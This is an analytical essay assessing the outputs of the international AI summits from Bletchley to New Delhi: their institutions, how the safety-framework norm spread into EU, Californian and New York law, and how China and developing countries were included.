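It is too early to score how much the guide is used, because the independent evaluators it is meant for have had it for less than five months. By the Geneva summit, an assessor could count the published evaluations that follow the guide.

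The fourth test is the most interesting, because the network began in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept the United States in the network and hosted its San Diego meeting. But the network changed its name there, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Britain became its coordinator at the same time.

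Gray found that zombie institutions often rename themselves to try to revive, and cooperation in Central Asia went through five such transformations in about twenty years. A new name is therefore a reason to look more closely. The network's work looks much the same as before, since testing was central to the first institutes from the start and the first guide came out after the name change. But its stated purpose has shifted. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, promised to keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". A member with that motive may leave when the work no longer serves its interests. An assessor whose criterion in 2024 was a lasting network on AI *safety* should record a pass with a reservation.

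The network would probably survive if the summits ended. Both of its recent meetings took place alongside big AI research conferences, which will go on whatever governments do.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel

The Bletchley governments commissioned a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio, and its second full edition came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition and had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

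The report survived Britain's change of government in 2024, which matters because the British institute provides the report's secretariat. The institute also coordinates the network, so the two most productive bodies to come out of the summits depend on a single national organisation. If a future British government cut the institute's budget, both could suffer.

Whether governments use the report is harder to establish. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page for the 2026 edition that names the country's representative on the panel, but this doesn't show that officials have read it. The report doesn't recommend specific policies, which probably helps it keep the support of so many governments but makes its influence difficult to trace. Good evidence would be a law, budget decision or testing rule whose drafters cite one of its findings.

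The report has also had a possible rival since 2025, when the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel presents its findings to the new annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's team had been publishing on the risks for two years by then, so the claim is true only if "global" and "opportunities" are read as excluding that team's work.

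The UN panel and Bengio's report complement each other for now. The report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the panel has a much wider subject and members from every region. Bengio also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, which makes open conflict unlikely but gives one person a heavy workload. Gray's main results showed no statistically clear effect from the number of competing organisations in a region, although her theory suggests that similar organisations weaken each other by competing for talent.

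The main test will come in 2027, when the UN panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report. Governments may then ask why they nominate experts to two panels. If Bengio's report ended because the UN panel did the same job equally well, Bletchley would deserve some credit for the successor. But ending it would be a loss if nobody else covered the severe risks in as much detail, even with a larger panel in place.

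The Dialogue is a more direct competitor because it duplicates what the summits' declarations do. The first one, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. No AI summit's official text has reached 100 signatories. The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the second Dialogue's co-chairs must also lead talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a UN review that September.

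If those talks succeed, another summit declaration of shared principles will add little. They may not succeed, since the first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. The Dialogue is less likely to make the summits' other products redundant, because it has no equivalent of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and neither UN body tests models.

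### An initiative from Paris

Founding members launched Current AI, a public-interest AI platform, in Paris with $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies. They hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI easily passes the first test, and few other summit products have started with so much money.

A large pledge to a grant-maker is an input, so an assessor cannot use it to judge the second and third tests. A grant-maker's output is the work it funds. The relevant evidence is the amount spent, a list of funded projects, and some sign that people outside the founding group use the results. Until that evidence is available, the assessor should leave the entries for those tests blank.

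Current AI has not yet been through a change of president in France. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted its launch, must leave office in May 2027. If his successor keeps funding it, or the foundations make up any shortfall, it will have passed a harder test than any in its first two years. It depends little on the summits, since its donors can give money whether or not leaders meet.

### The summit series as an institution

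The series has no charter, budget or permanent staff. In January 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argued that the series should become more formal. Its thirty authors, including Bengio, compared several options for each part of the design and mostly chose intermediate ones. For the secretariat, for example, they preferred a small permanent team working with staff appointed by the host. They rejected both a small working group run by each host and a fully independent office.

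They also wanted to split participation into two tracks. Leading AI countries and companies would deal with the most advanced systems, while a much wider group would discuss AI in the public interest.

Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (2026) that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat.

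| Proposal of January 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small permanent secretariat plus the host's own team | Not adopted |
| Leading AI countries choose hosts by bids and votes, two years ahead, with regional rotation | Partly adopted: the next two hosts are known, but there is no formal system of bids |
| The previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together | Not adopted |
| Technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits | Not adopted, though the institutes' network meets separately |
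| Two tracks of participation | Not adopted |

The summit series has made real progress on securing hosts. Shortly before the Paris summit, GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* pointed out that there were no public plans for the series after it. Now Switzerland is due to host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, and the Swiss president has said that he looks forward to working with the Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). His remark could lead to joint planning between hosts, but so far it is only a courtesy.

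There is a good case for keeping the summits informal. Velasco and colleagues counted it as a strength that the series had met regularly without a formal framework, and the G7 has lasted half a century without a permanent secretariat. A government that rejects global governance of AI, as the United States does, may still attend a meeting that creates no organisation. Governments would also have to spend time agreeing on where to put a secretariat, who pays for it and who belongs. The organisations Gray classes as zombies all had secretariats, and a permanent office might keep the summit series going for years after leaders had lost interest, when it would be better to stop.

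The drawback of changing hosts is that each one starts almost from scratch. Velasco and colleagues noted that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety and that later ones might not. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate for the summit, but the Emirates don't have to keep her team's records or continue its unfinished work. The agenda can also change completely from one year to the next, as it did when the focus moved away from safety.

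The series needs reliable records and handovers more than it needs an organisation. Two or three people who kept the list of pledges, collected progress reports and briefed the next host would fix the worst of the problem at little cost, and few governments would have reason to object. The full proposal's bigger flaw is that it lets the leading AI countries choose the hosts. Countries outside that group now have some influence because any of them might host, and they would probably resist losing it.

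The five tests give these results for the four bodies. For the summit series, the last test is whether it could continue if a host dropped out.

| Test | Institutes' network | Safety Report | Current AI | Summit series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, staff and money | Yes, through its members | Yes, but reliant on Britain | Yes | Weak; each host supplies its own |
| Produces work | Yes, slowly | Yes, steadily | Blank until there is a list of results | Yes, though mostly texts |
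| Others use the work | Too early | Little firm evidence | Blank | Some; companies published frameworks promised at Seoul |
| Survived a change of government | Yes, under a new name | Yes, in Britain | Not yet tested | Yes, in Britain and the United States |
| Would outlast the summits | Probably | Probably, while somebody pays | Probably | Doubtful if a host dropped out |

### What the Nuclear Security Summits left behind

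The closest precedent is the series of nuclear security summits, which ended by design. Between 2010 and 2016, leaders of around fifty countries met four times, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. These meetings produced no treaty, like the AI summits, but they relied on specific national promises, which most AI summits have not done. Each government could announce what it would do at home, and groups of governments could make joint pledges that the others did not have to join.

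Many of the promises made at the Nuclear Security Summits were easy to check. In 2010, for example, Ukraine pledged to give up all its highly enriched uranium within two years, and the last of it left the country in March 2012. In March 2016 the White House counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits and reported that governments had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. The White House was not a neutral judge, because it had started the summits, and governments largely reported their own progress. But the removal of uranium from a country is firm evidence that a promise was kept. President Obama said that governments had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 sites in 30 countries.

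The organisers also planned for the end of the summit series. At the last summit, leaders adopted action plans for five existing bodies: the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol and two partnerships of governments. About forty countries set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's general conference.

The legacy was uneven.

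- **The material** that countries had given up stayed gone. This was probably the summits' most durable result, and it needed no institution to maintain it.
- **The law** lasted too. Pressure from the summits helped to bring in enough ratifications for a stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material, which took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the final meeting. Its members held a review conference in 2022.
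- **The IAEA** had its own staff, budget and conferences, and carried on with its nuclear security work.
- **The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism**, one of the two partnerships, had the United States and Russia as co-chairs. It paused its official meetings in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

In 2023, after the nuclear security summits had ended, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that rates countries' nuclear security, found conditions getting worse in dozens of places for the first time since its index began in 2012. It is impossible to say whether more summits would have prevented this, since relations between the nuclear powers had deteriorated for other reasons and Russia had already stayed away from the last summit.

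An assessor of the Nuclear Security Summit in April 2016 might have given its five action plans and new contact group the same mark. The fifth test would have distinguished between them, because the IAEA could keep working without leaders' attention, while the Global Initiative depended on two governments continuing to talk to each other. The AI institutes' network depends on Britain and, to a lesser extent, the United States, so it resembles the Global Initiative more than its technical work suggests.

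AI summits would also find it harder to hand over their work, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. If the series stopped after 2028, the institutes could continue testing and the UN panel could continue its scientific work, but no official body would follow up on the companies' promises. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI has pledged to track past and future summit commitments. It is a non-profit whose partners include several of the companies that made those commitments, so someone without such ties should check its assessments.

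## Judging whether a summit set the agenda and spread norms

A summit can matter without creating a lasting organisation if it changes what governments discuss or what they expect of AI developers. Agenda-setting means that an issue gets attention, while norm diffusion means that a standard of proper conduct spreads beyond the actors who first adopted it. The two need different evidence, though people often treat them as one kind of influence.

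Britain's Bletchley summit set the agenda without spreading norms. It got the United States and China to sign a text about catastrophic harm. Yet *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that Britain itself still did not regulate the development of frontier AI, although a new government had promised to do so.

A summit can easily get too much credit for attention to an issue. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Five years later the British government hosted a summit on severe risks at Bletchley. But ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and alarmed many people well before the summit. If parliament had debated severe AI risks twice a month before ChatGPT, ten times a month just before the government announced the summit, and twelve times a month afterwards, the summit could be credited with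 at most two of the ten extra monthly debates.

### How norms spread

Political scientists usually describe the spread of a norm in the three stages set out by Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*:

- **Emergence:** a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade the first governments to adopt a standard. They usually need an organisation or forum from which to do it.
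- **Cascade:** once enough governments have adopted the standard, others follow quickly, often without any pressure at home, because they want to belong or to look respectable.
- **Internalisation:** people take the standard for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the spread of a norm seldom speeds up before roughly a third of the world's states have accepted it. Women's suffrage began to spread faster at about that point. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention launched the American campaign, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on landmines also sped up at around a third, growing from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 by December.

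They offer the one-third figure tentatively, and admit that nobody can explain why norms tip or predict when. It also matters which states adopt a norm. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support for the ban probably counted for more than that of a country with no mines. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objected that research of this kind tends to treat diffusion as teaching by foreign campaigners. He argued that local officials and thinkers usually rework an outside idea to fit what they already believe. They "prune" the parts that don't fit and "graft" the rest onto an existing norm. His evidence came from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. In the early 1990s its members adapted a European idea about security cooperation and set up regular security dialogues. Later in the decade they largely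 rejected a proposal to comment on each other's internal affairs, because it would have weakened their rule against interference.

An assessor who looks only for text copied from a summit will therefore miss some of the summit's influence. But a government can cut so much from a norm that little of it is left, so the assessor should decide in advance which part is essential.

The two theories suggest four signs that a norm is spreading.

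| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | Later texts contain the same distinctive phrases or duties | Both texts may draw on an older source |
| Adoption without pressure | Governments adopt the standard although no host, ally or campaign at home pushed them | Pressure is often private |
| Entry into law | A law or regulation includes the standard, with penalties | Legislators may have had the idea independently |
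| Criticism of violators | Others object to a breach, and the violator makes excuses | Some campaigners criticise everybody |

Excuses for violating a norm are good evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have done if there had been no norm against them. Anthropic's public explanation for dropping its commitment to pause is similar, although the Seoul text required companies to explain such changes.

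None of the four signs shows that a norm came from a summit. The evidence for that is strong if the later text names the summit, moderate if its drafters credit the summit, and weak if it is only a resemblance or closeness in time.

### From company policy to law

The norm that frontier developers should publish a safety framework is the best candidate for a success, because it has got further into law than any other standard in the summits' texts.

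**The first policies (2023).** Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, about six weeks before Bletchley, so the summits did not invent the norm. But Britain had already announced the summit and its objectives by then, and seven developers published their policies just before it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the summit, so Bletchley probably deserves credit for speeding up publication.

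In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to adopt by a set deadline a practice that a few companies already followed. The link to the summit is clear. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Seoul gave a platform to the "norm entrepreneurs" promoting the practice.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and review the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market. The Code's recitals and its commitment on frameworks cite the EU's AI Act but no summit. The Code does name the international network of safety institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit, as a possible source of information about risks.

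The Code's drafters provide better evidence. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the Code had built on commitments from earlier summits. The paper's thirty authors included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both helped lead the drafting. This suggests a moderate link between the summits and the Code. However, the Code was still a draft at the time, and the paper argued for continuing the summits, so its authors had a reason to be generous in crediting them.

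The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), as of July 2025 the AI Office was due to enforce the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for their frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, traces the bill to a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. Its account of the bill's origins does not mention a summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so his interest in regulating these companies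 predates that summit.

SB 53 still has a weak to moderate indirect link to the Seoul summit. Senator Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. All four companies made such promises at Seoul, but they had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, so the statement could refer to either or both.

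New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53, so the original bill did not copy California's law, though the final version partly does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but thought it too broad, and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the two laws now have the same revenue threshold and that New York's maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The documented influence on the final act is therefore California's. To credit the Seoul summit with more than a resemblance, an assessor would need a sponsor's speech or memo that mentions the summit.

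| Step | Documented link to a summit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First company policies, 2023 | Moderate: the first predates Bletchley, but seven developers published days before it | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Direct: companies made them at Seoul | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Moderate: two of its drafters put their names to a paper that credits the summits | Voluntary, but tied to binding law |
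| California's SB 53, 2025 | Weak to moderate: its author's office cites voluntary commitments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Weak: the final version follows California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York has already prepared to enforce its law. The state opened a registration portal for developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

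Congress could still undo much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, so the norm could be removed from state law but backed by a stronger federal law.

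### What the legislators kept

The framework norm changed when it became law, much as Acharya would expect. The EU grafted it onto the AI Act and replaced the Seoul language of severe risk with the Act's own term, "systemic risk". Before releasing a model, a company must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and assess the model again. This keeps much of the most demanding promise made at Seoul, to stop work on a model whose risks are too high.

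California's law leaves out more. It requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, reduces risks and decides whether to release a model, but it prescribes no particular standard for doing so. The ten topics a framework must cover do not include conditions for halting development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and will have to rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions.

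But California also made it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework, with a fine of up to $1 million, and required companies to publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing a framework. Seoul had neither rule. California adopted the Seoul norm if its essential part is publication, but not if it is the promise to stop. The EU adopted the publication part only partially. Under the Code, companies must show the full framework to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

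On Finnemore and Sikkink's scale, the norm is still emerging. Even if the EU's version counts, it covers only 27 countries, or 14% of the UN's 193 members, and in the United States only a few states have adopted the norm. Counting countries is a rough guide because most have no frontier developer to regulate. The United States and China matter most, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025.

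There is also little sign of adoption without pressure. Three campaign groups sponsored SB 53, and a large coalition and Anthropic supported it. This is typical of the first stage, when governments rarely act unless people at home push them. But states have kept legislating after President Trump warned them not to, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Legislators who act despite such pressure presumably believe in what they are doing, but this doesn't show why they came to believe in it.

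The Seoul summit probably helped spread the norm among companies and into the EU's Code. It may also have helped in California, but there is no good evidence yet that it mattered in New York.

### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

While the safety-framework norm was entering law, the summits were focusing less on severe risk. They dropped "safety" from their names after Bletchley, and their texts changed too.

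| Main text | How it treats severe risks | What it proposes to do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intends it | Shared research and national policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Gives examples: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Identify risk thresholds, ideally with proposals before Paris |
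| Paris Statement, 2025 | Mentions safety in general terms, with nothing on catastrophic harm | Notes the companies' promises from Seoul |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Treats security as one of many topics | Voluntary measures by industry and policies that enable innovation |

The decline came abruptly, between Seoul and Paris. Seoul widened the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity, but its ministers were more specific about severe risks than Bletchley's signatories had been.

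Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the break a loss. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that the Paris organisers had cut risk from the agenda rather than just given it a lower priority. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, the new scientific report was discussed in a back room, and the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already discussing the wider effects of AI, so on this reading the summits gave up the one subject that other forums did not cover. Velasco and colleagues had warned of this a month earlier, noting that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems and that a clear, limited scope had helped the Montreal Protocol succeed.

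Others think the change corrected an agenda that was too narrow. AI may affect workers, schools and languages in every country, including the many that have no frontier developer. Velasco and colleagues admitted that a summit on advanced AI alone might seem too focused on the negatives. The wider agenda also attracted far more signatories, and Alanoca and Okolo credit New Delhi with moving attention away from Western priorities.

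The subjects that replaced severe risk help show which of the two readings is right. If the shift was a correction, harms that the earlier summits had neglected should have gained attention. Some did. The Paris signatories backed a network to study AI's effects on jobs, and companies at New Delhi promised more testing in underrepresented languages. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of present-day harms in Paris was notably muted too. Alanoca and Okolo, who care more about those harms than about catastrophes, concluded that the summits had never put societal impact at the centre and had now sidelined it altogether. They thought most of the attention went to innovation and national AI champions. Observers with different priorities therefore agree that investment and growth gained the most, which favours the dilution reading. A government whose main concern is access to the technology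 could reasonably disagree.

It is less clear that any summit caused the change. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, credited JD Vance's speech in Paris with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. If so, it got only part of what it wanted. The final text named UN processes, and the United States did not sign it. France had also chosen the word "action" and a wider set of themes before Vance arrived. The change in agenda seems to have come more from the French hosts and the new American administration than from the summit itself.

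In New Delhi, governments' silence about severe risks looks more like a loss of interest than a sign that they had accepted the need to manage those risks. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms that disappear from debate because everybody takes them for granted, such as the rule that women may vote, but compliance with such norms is almost automatic. Several companies did not keep even the simplest Seoul promise, and Congress is still arguing about who should regulate them.

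### What would count as failure

Critics can fairly object that every summit would pass this test. The same people attend AI summits, advise governments and draft codes, so a determined host will always find some trace of its summit in a later law. Bengio, for example, is connected to Bletchley's scientific report, the EU's Code and the UN's scientific panel.

Norms do fail, however, and researchers can tell when they have. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the temperance movement was powerful but never reached a tipping point. For a summit, an assessor could write down the following conditions beforehand and count each as a failure:

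- **No lasting attention:** a year later, the issue takes up no more space at the next summit, the G7 or the UN than it did before.
- **No new adopters:** after three years, nobody outside the original signatories has adopted the standard.
- **No credit:** governments have adopted the standard, but neither their texts nor their drafters mention the summit, and an older source explains it just as well.
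- **No substance:** adopters have kept the label and dropped the part that the assessor identified as essential.
- **No reaction:** when somebody openly breaks the standard, nobody objects and the violator does not bother to explain.

It also helps to choose which laws to examine before looking for influence. An assessor could take the next ten AI laws from countries that endorsed a summit's standard and the next ten from countries that did not. Finding the standard in six laws from the first group and two from the second would be some evidence of influence, though selection effects could explain part of the gap. If four laws in each group contain it, the summit probably made little difference, even if the host can cite many examples of apparent influence.

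The safety-framework norm meets the criteria for new adopters and reaction, because more companies adopted it and campaigners criticised those that fell short. Its results on credit and substance are mixed. Severe risk fails the first condition for an agenda item within the summit series, because it had a smaller place on the agenda in Paris and New Delhi than at Bletchley.

The Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds of severe risk has nearly failed. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The EU's Code leaves each company to define and justify its own risk tiers. California's law sets a minimum scale for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), but it lets each developer decide which capabilities would make a model that dangerous. Governments have started to require companies to have thresholds but have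 not agreed on what those should be.

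## Judging the inclusion of China and the Global South

The main reason for wanting China at an AI summit is that its developers build some of the most powerful models. A shared threshold for severe risk would achieve little if China stayed outside it.

The case for including the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) is about legitimacy. AI will affect these countries, but they have had little say in how companies build it or what rules apply. A testing agreement could still work without most of them, because few have a frontier developer.

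When a country doesn't sign a summit text, the size of the gap in coverage depends on how much frontier development happens there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. A text that both countries sign therefore covers at least 90% of that computing power, while one without China covers at most 85% and one without the United States at most 25%. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for frontier development, since companies can rent machines abroad, but by this measure fifty extra signatures from countries without such machines would hardly narrow the gap.

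The same measure would not work for legitimacy, because it would give the most weight to the countries that least need help to be heard. An assessor should therefore score China and the Global South separately. With a single inclusion score, a summit that drew ninety small states but not China could score the same as one that drew China but not those states.

China's presence at a summit is no substitute for that of other developing countries, even though China calls itself one and often speaks up for the others. At Bletchley, for example, its delegation called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

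### A ladder of inclusion

Including a country can mean anything from inviting it to the summit to supplying it with computer chips. The forms of inclusion below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Step | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | The guest list | The host may invite a country only to the minor sessions |
| Present | The list of participants | Delegates can attend without speaking to anyone who matters |
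| Sent a senior delegate | The delegate's rank | Rank may reflect relations with the host, or a holiday at home |
| Signed | The list of signatories | A signature costs little if the text requires nothing |
| Shaped the text | Changes between drafts, chairs of working groups | Governments exaggerate their own influence |
| Took on duties | Promises with a named actor | The promise may cover what the country already does |
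| Received benefits | Money, training or computing time delivered | Announcements are easier to find than deliveries |

The countries named in a summit's statement can differ from those on its list of participants. Eight of the 27 countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including Kenya and Nigeria, are missing from the official list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They may have joined by video, or the list may be incomplete. China is on the list but is not named in the statement.

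Taking on duties matters most for China, because only duties close the gap. For poorer countries, shaping the text and receiving benefits matter most.

### China at the four summits

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment by the host | Ministers' sessions only | Ministers' session only | Alongside heads of government | Speech at the plenary session |
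| Head of delegation | Vice-minister | Not named on the official list | Vice-premier | Vice-minister |
| Signed the main text | Yes | Neither text | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese companies signed up to the Seoul pledges by then | Pledges did not exist | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Britain invited China to Bletchley but limited its role. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. The Japan Times (2023) reported that on the second day Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and Wu did not appear in the group photograph, though his ministry later said he had attended the ministerial meeting. The Seoul summit's organisers used the same invitation list, according to CSIS, but this time China signed nothing.

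China's participation peaked at the Paris summit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement of the visit, *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), describes Zhang Guoqing as Xi's personal envoy and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. China Daily (2025) showed him in the group photograph with heads of government. China also used the summit to launch a national AI safety association.

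A year later, the head of the Chinese delegation was again a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and suggests that the clash with Chinese New Year may be one reason. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) instead presents the thin Chinese presence as a sign of growing competition with the United States, though both explanations could be true.

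Yet China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and had some part in preparing it. I-AIIG (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that its vice-dean, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. It said he joined several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. The institute has an interest in advertising his role and did not say which recommendations the organisers accepted. Still, sending a small delegation to the summit is weak evidence that a country had no influence on the text.

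The rank of a country's delegate is also an unreliable guide to whether the country will sign. The United States refused to sign in Paris even though it had sent its vice-president, and later signed in New Delhi with only its science director attending.

The record on duties is poor. The New Delhi Declaration gave China no duties, so the evidence has to come from Chinese companies. Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues hoped that firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would endorse the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but none of the three is among the 20 signatories. Tencent attended the Seoul summit without signing. By December 2025, 12 of the 17 signatories from other countries had published safety frameworks, but none of the Chinese signatories had.

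Published frameworks may understate how much Chinese companies do to manage AI risks. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants noted that risk categories from the International AI Safety Report, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese AI law. A Chinese company could therefore manage some of these risks because the state requires it, without publishing a framework. An assessor who wants to know whether the gap is closing should look at Chinese regulation as well as summit pledges, and then consider how much of that regulation the summits caused.

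China also has more forums to choose from than it did. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the summit series was the only AI forum outside the UN where China considered itself a founding member. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. According to the participants at the same meeting, it had no Western members and few African ones, and looked more like an effort to keep up appearances than a source of clear commitments. But if China sends another quiet delegation to Geneva, the date will no longer be an excuse, and a preference for its own organisation will be a more likely explanation than it was in New Delhi.

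### The Global South before and at New Delhi

Developing countries attended the first two summits but did not host them. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the declaration at Bletchley, and most of them signed the ministers' statement at Seoul. But the ten countries that adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul were all rich. India then co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, which put it in the strongest position to shape the text.

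The huge attendance at the New Delhi summit is a poor measure of what other countries gained. The published figures conflict, and all of them count Indian students together with foreign delegates. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, described the open admission as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. It benefited the young engineers who came, but it didn't give countries such as Mozambique a say.

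Counting countries is a better way to judge inclusion. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, and 90 signed the outcome document, so at least 28 or so took part without signing. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists all 27 EU members as signatories but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, signed at the three earlier summits but not in New Delhi.

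It is harder to tell who shaped the text. India chose the themes, and working groups prepared the results. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, names India, Singapore and Canada as co-chairs of the science group, so one of its three chairs came from a developing country. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, much of the declaration's language came from earlier UN resolutions. Developing countries vote on those, so they had probably influenced some of the wording before the summit. DGA Group noted that the final text left out the word "inclusivity", although India had presented the summit as the inclusive one.

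Access to computing power is the provision that matters most to many poorer countries, but the declaration does not name it. The text has only the vaguer term "AI resources" and a line on research infrastructure for science. It contains no promise to supply chips or computing time, and it entitles no country to request them.

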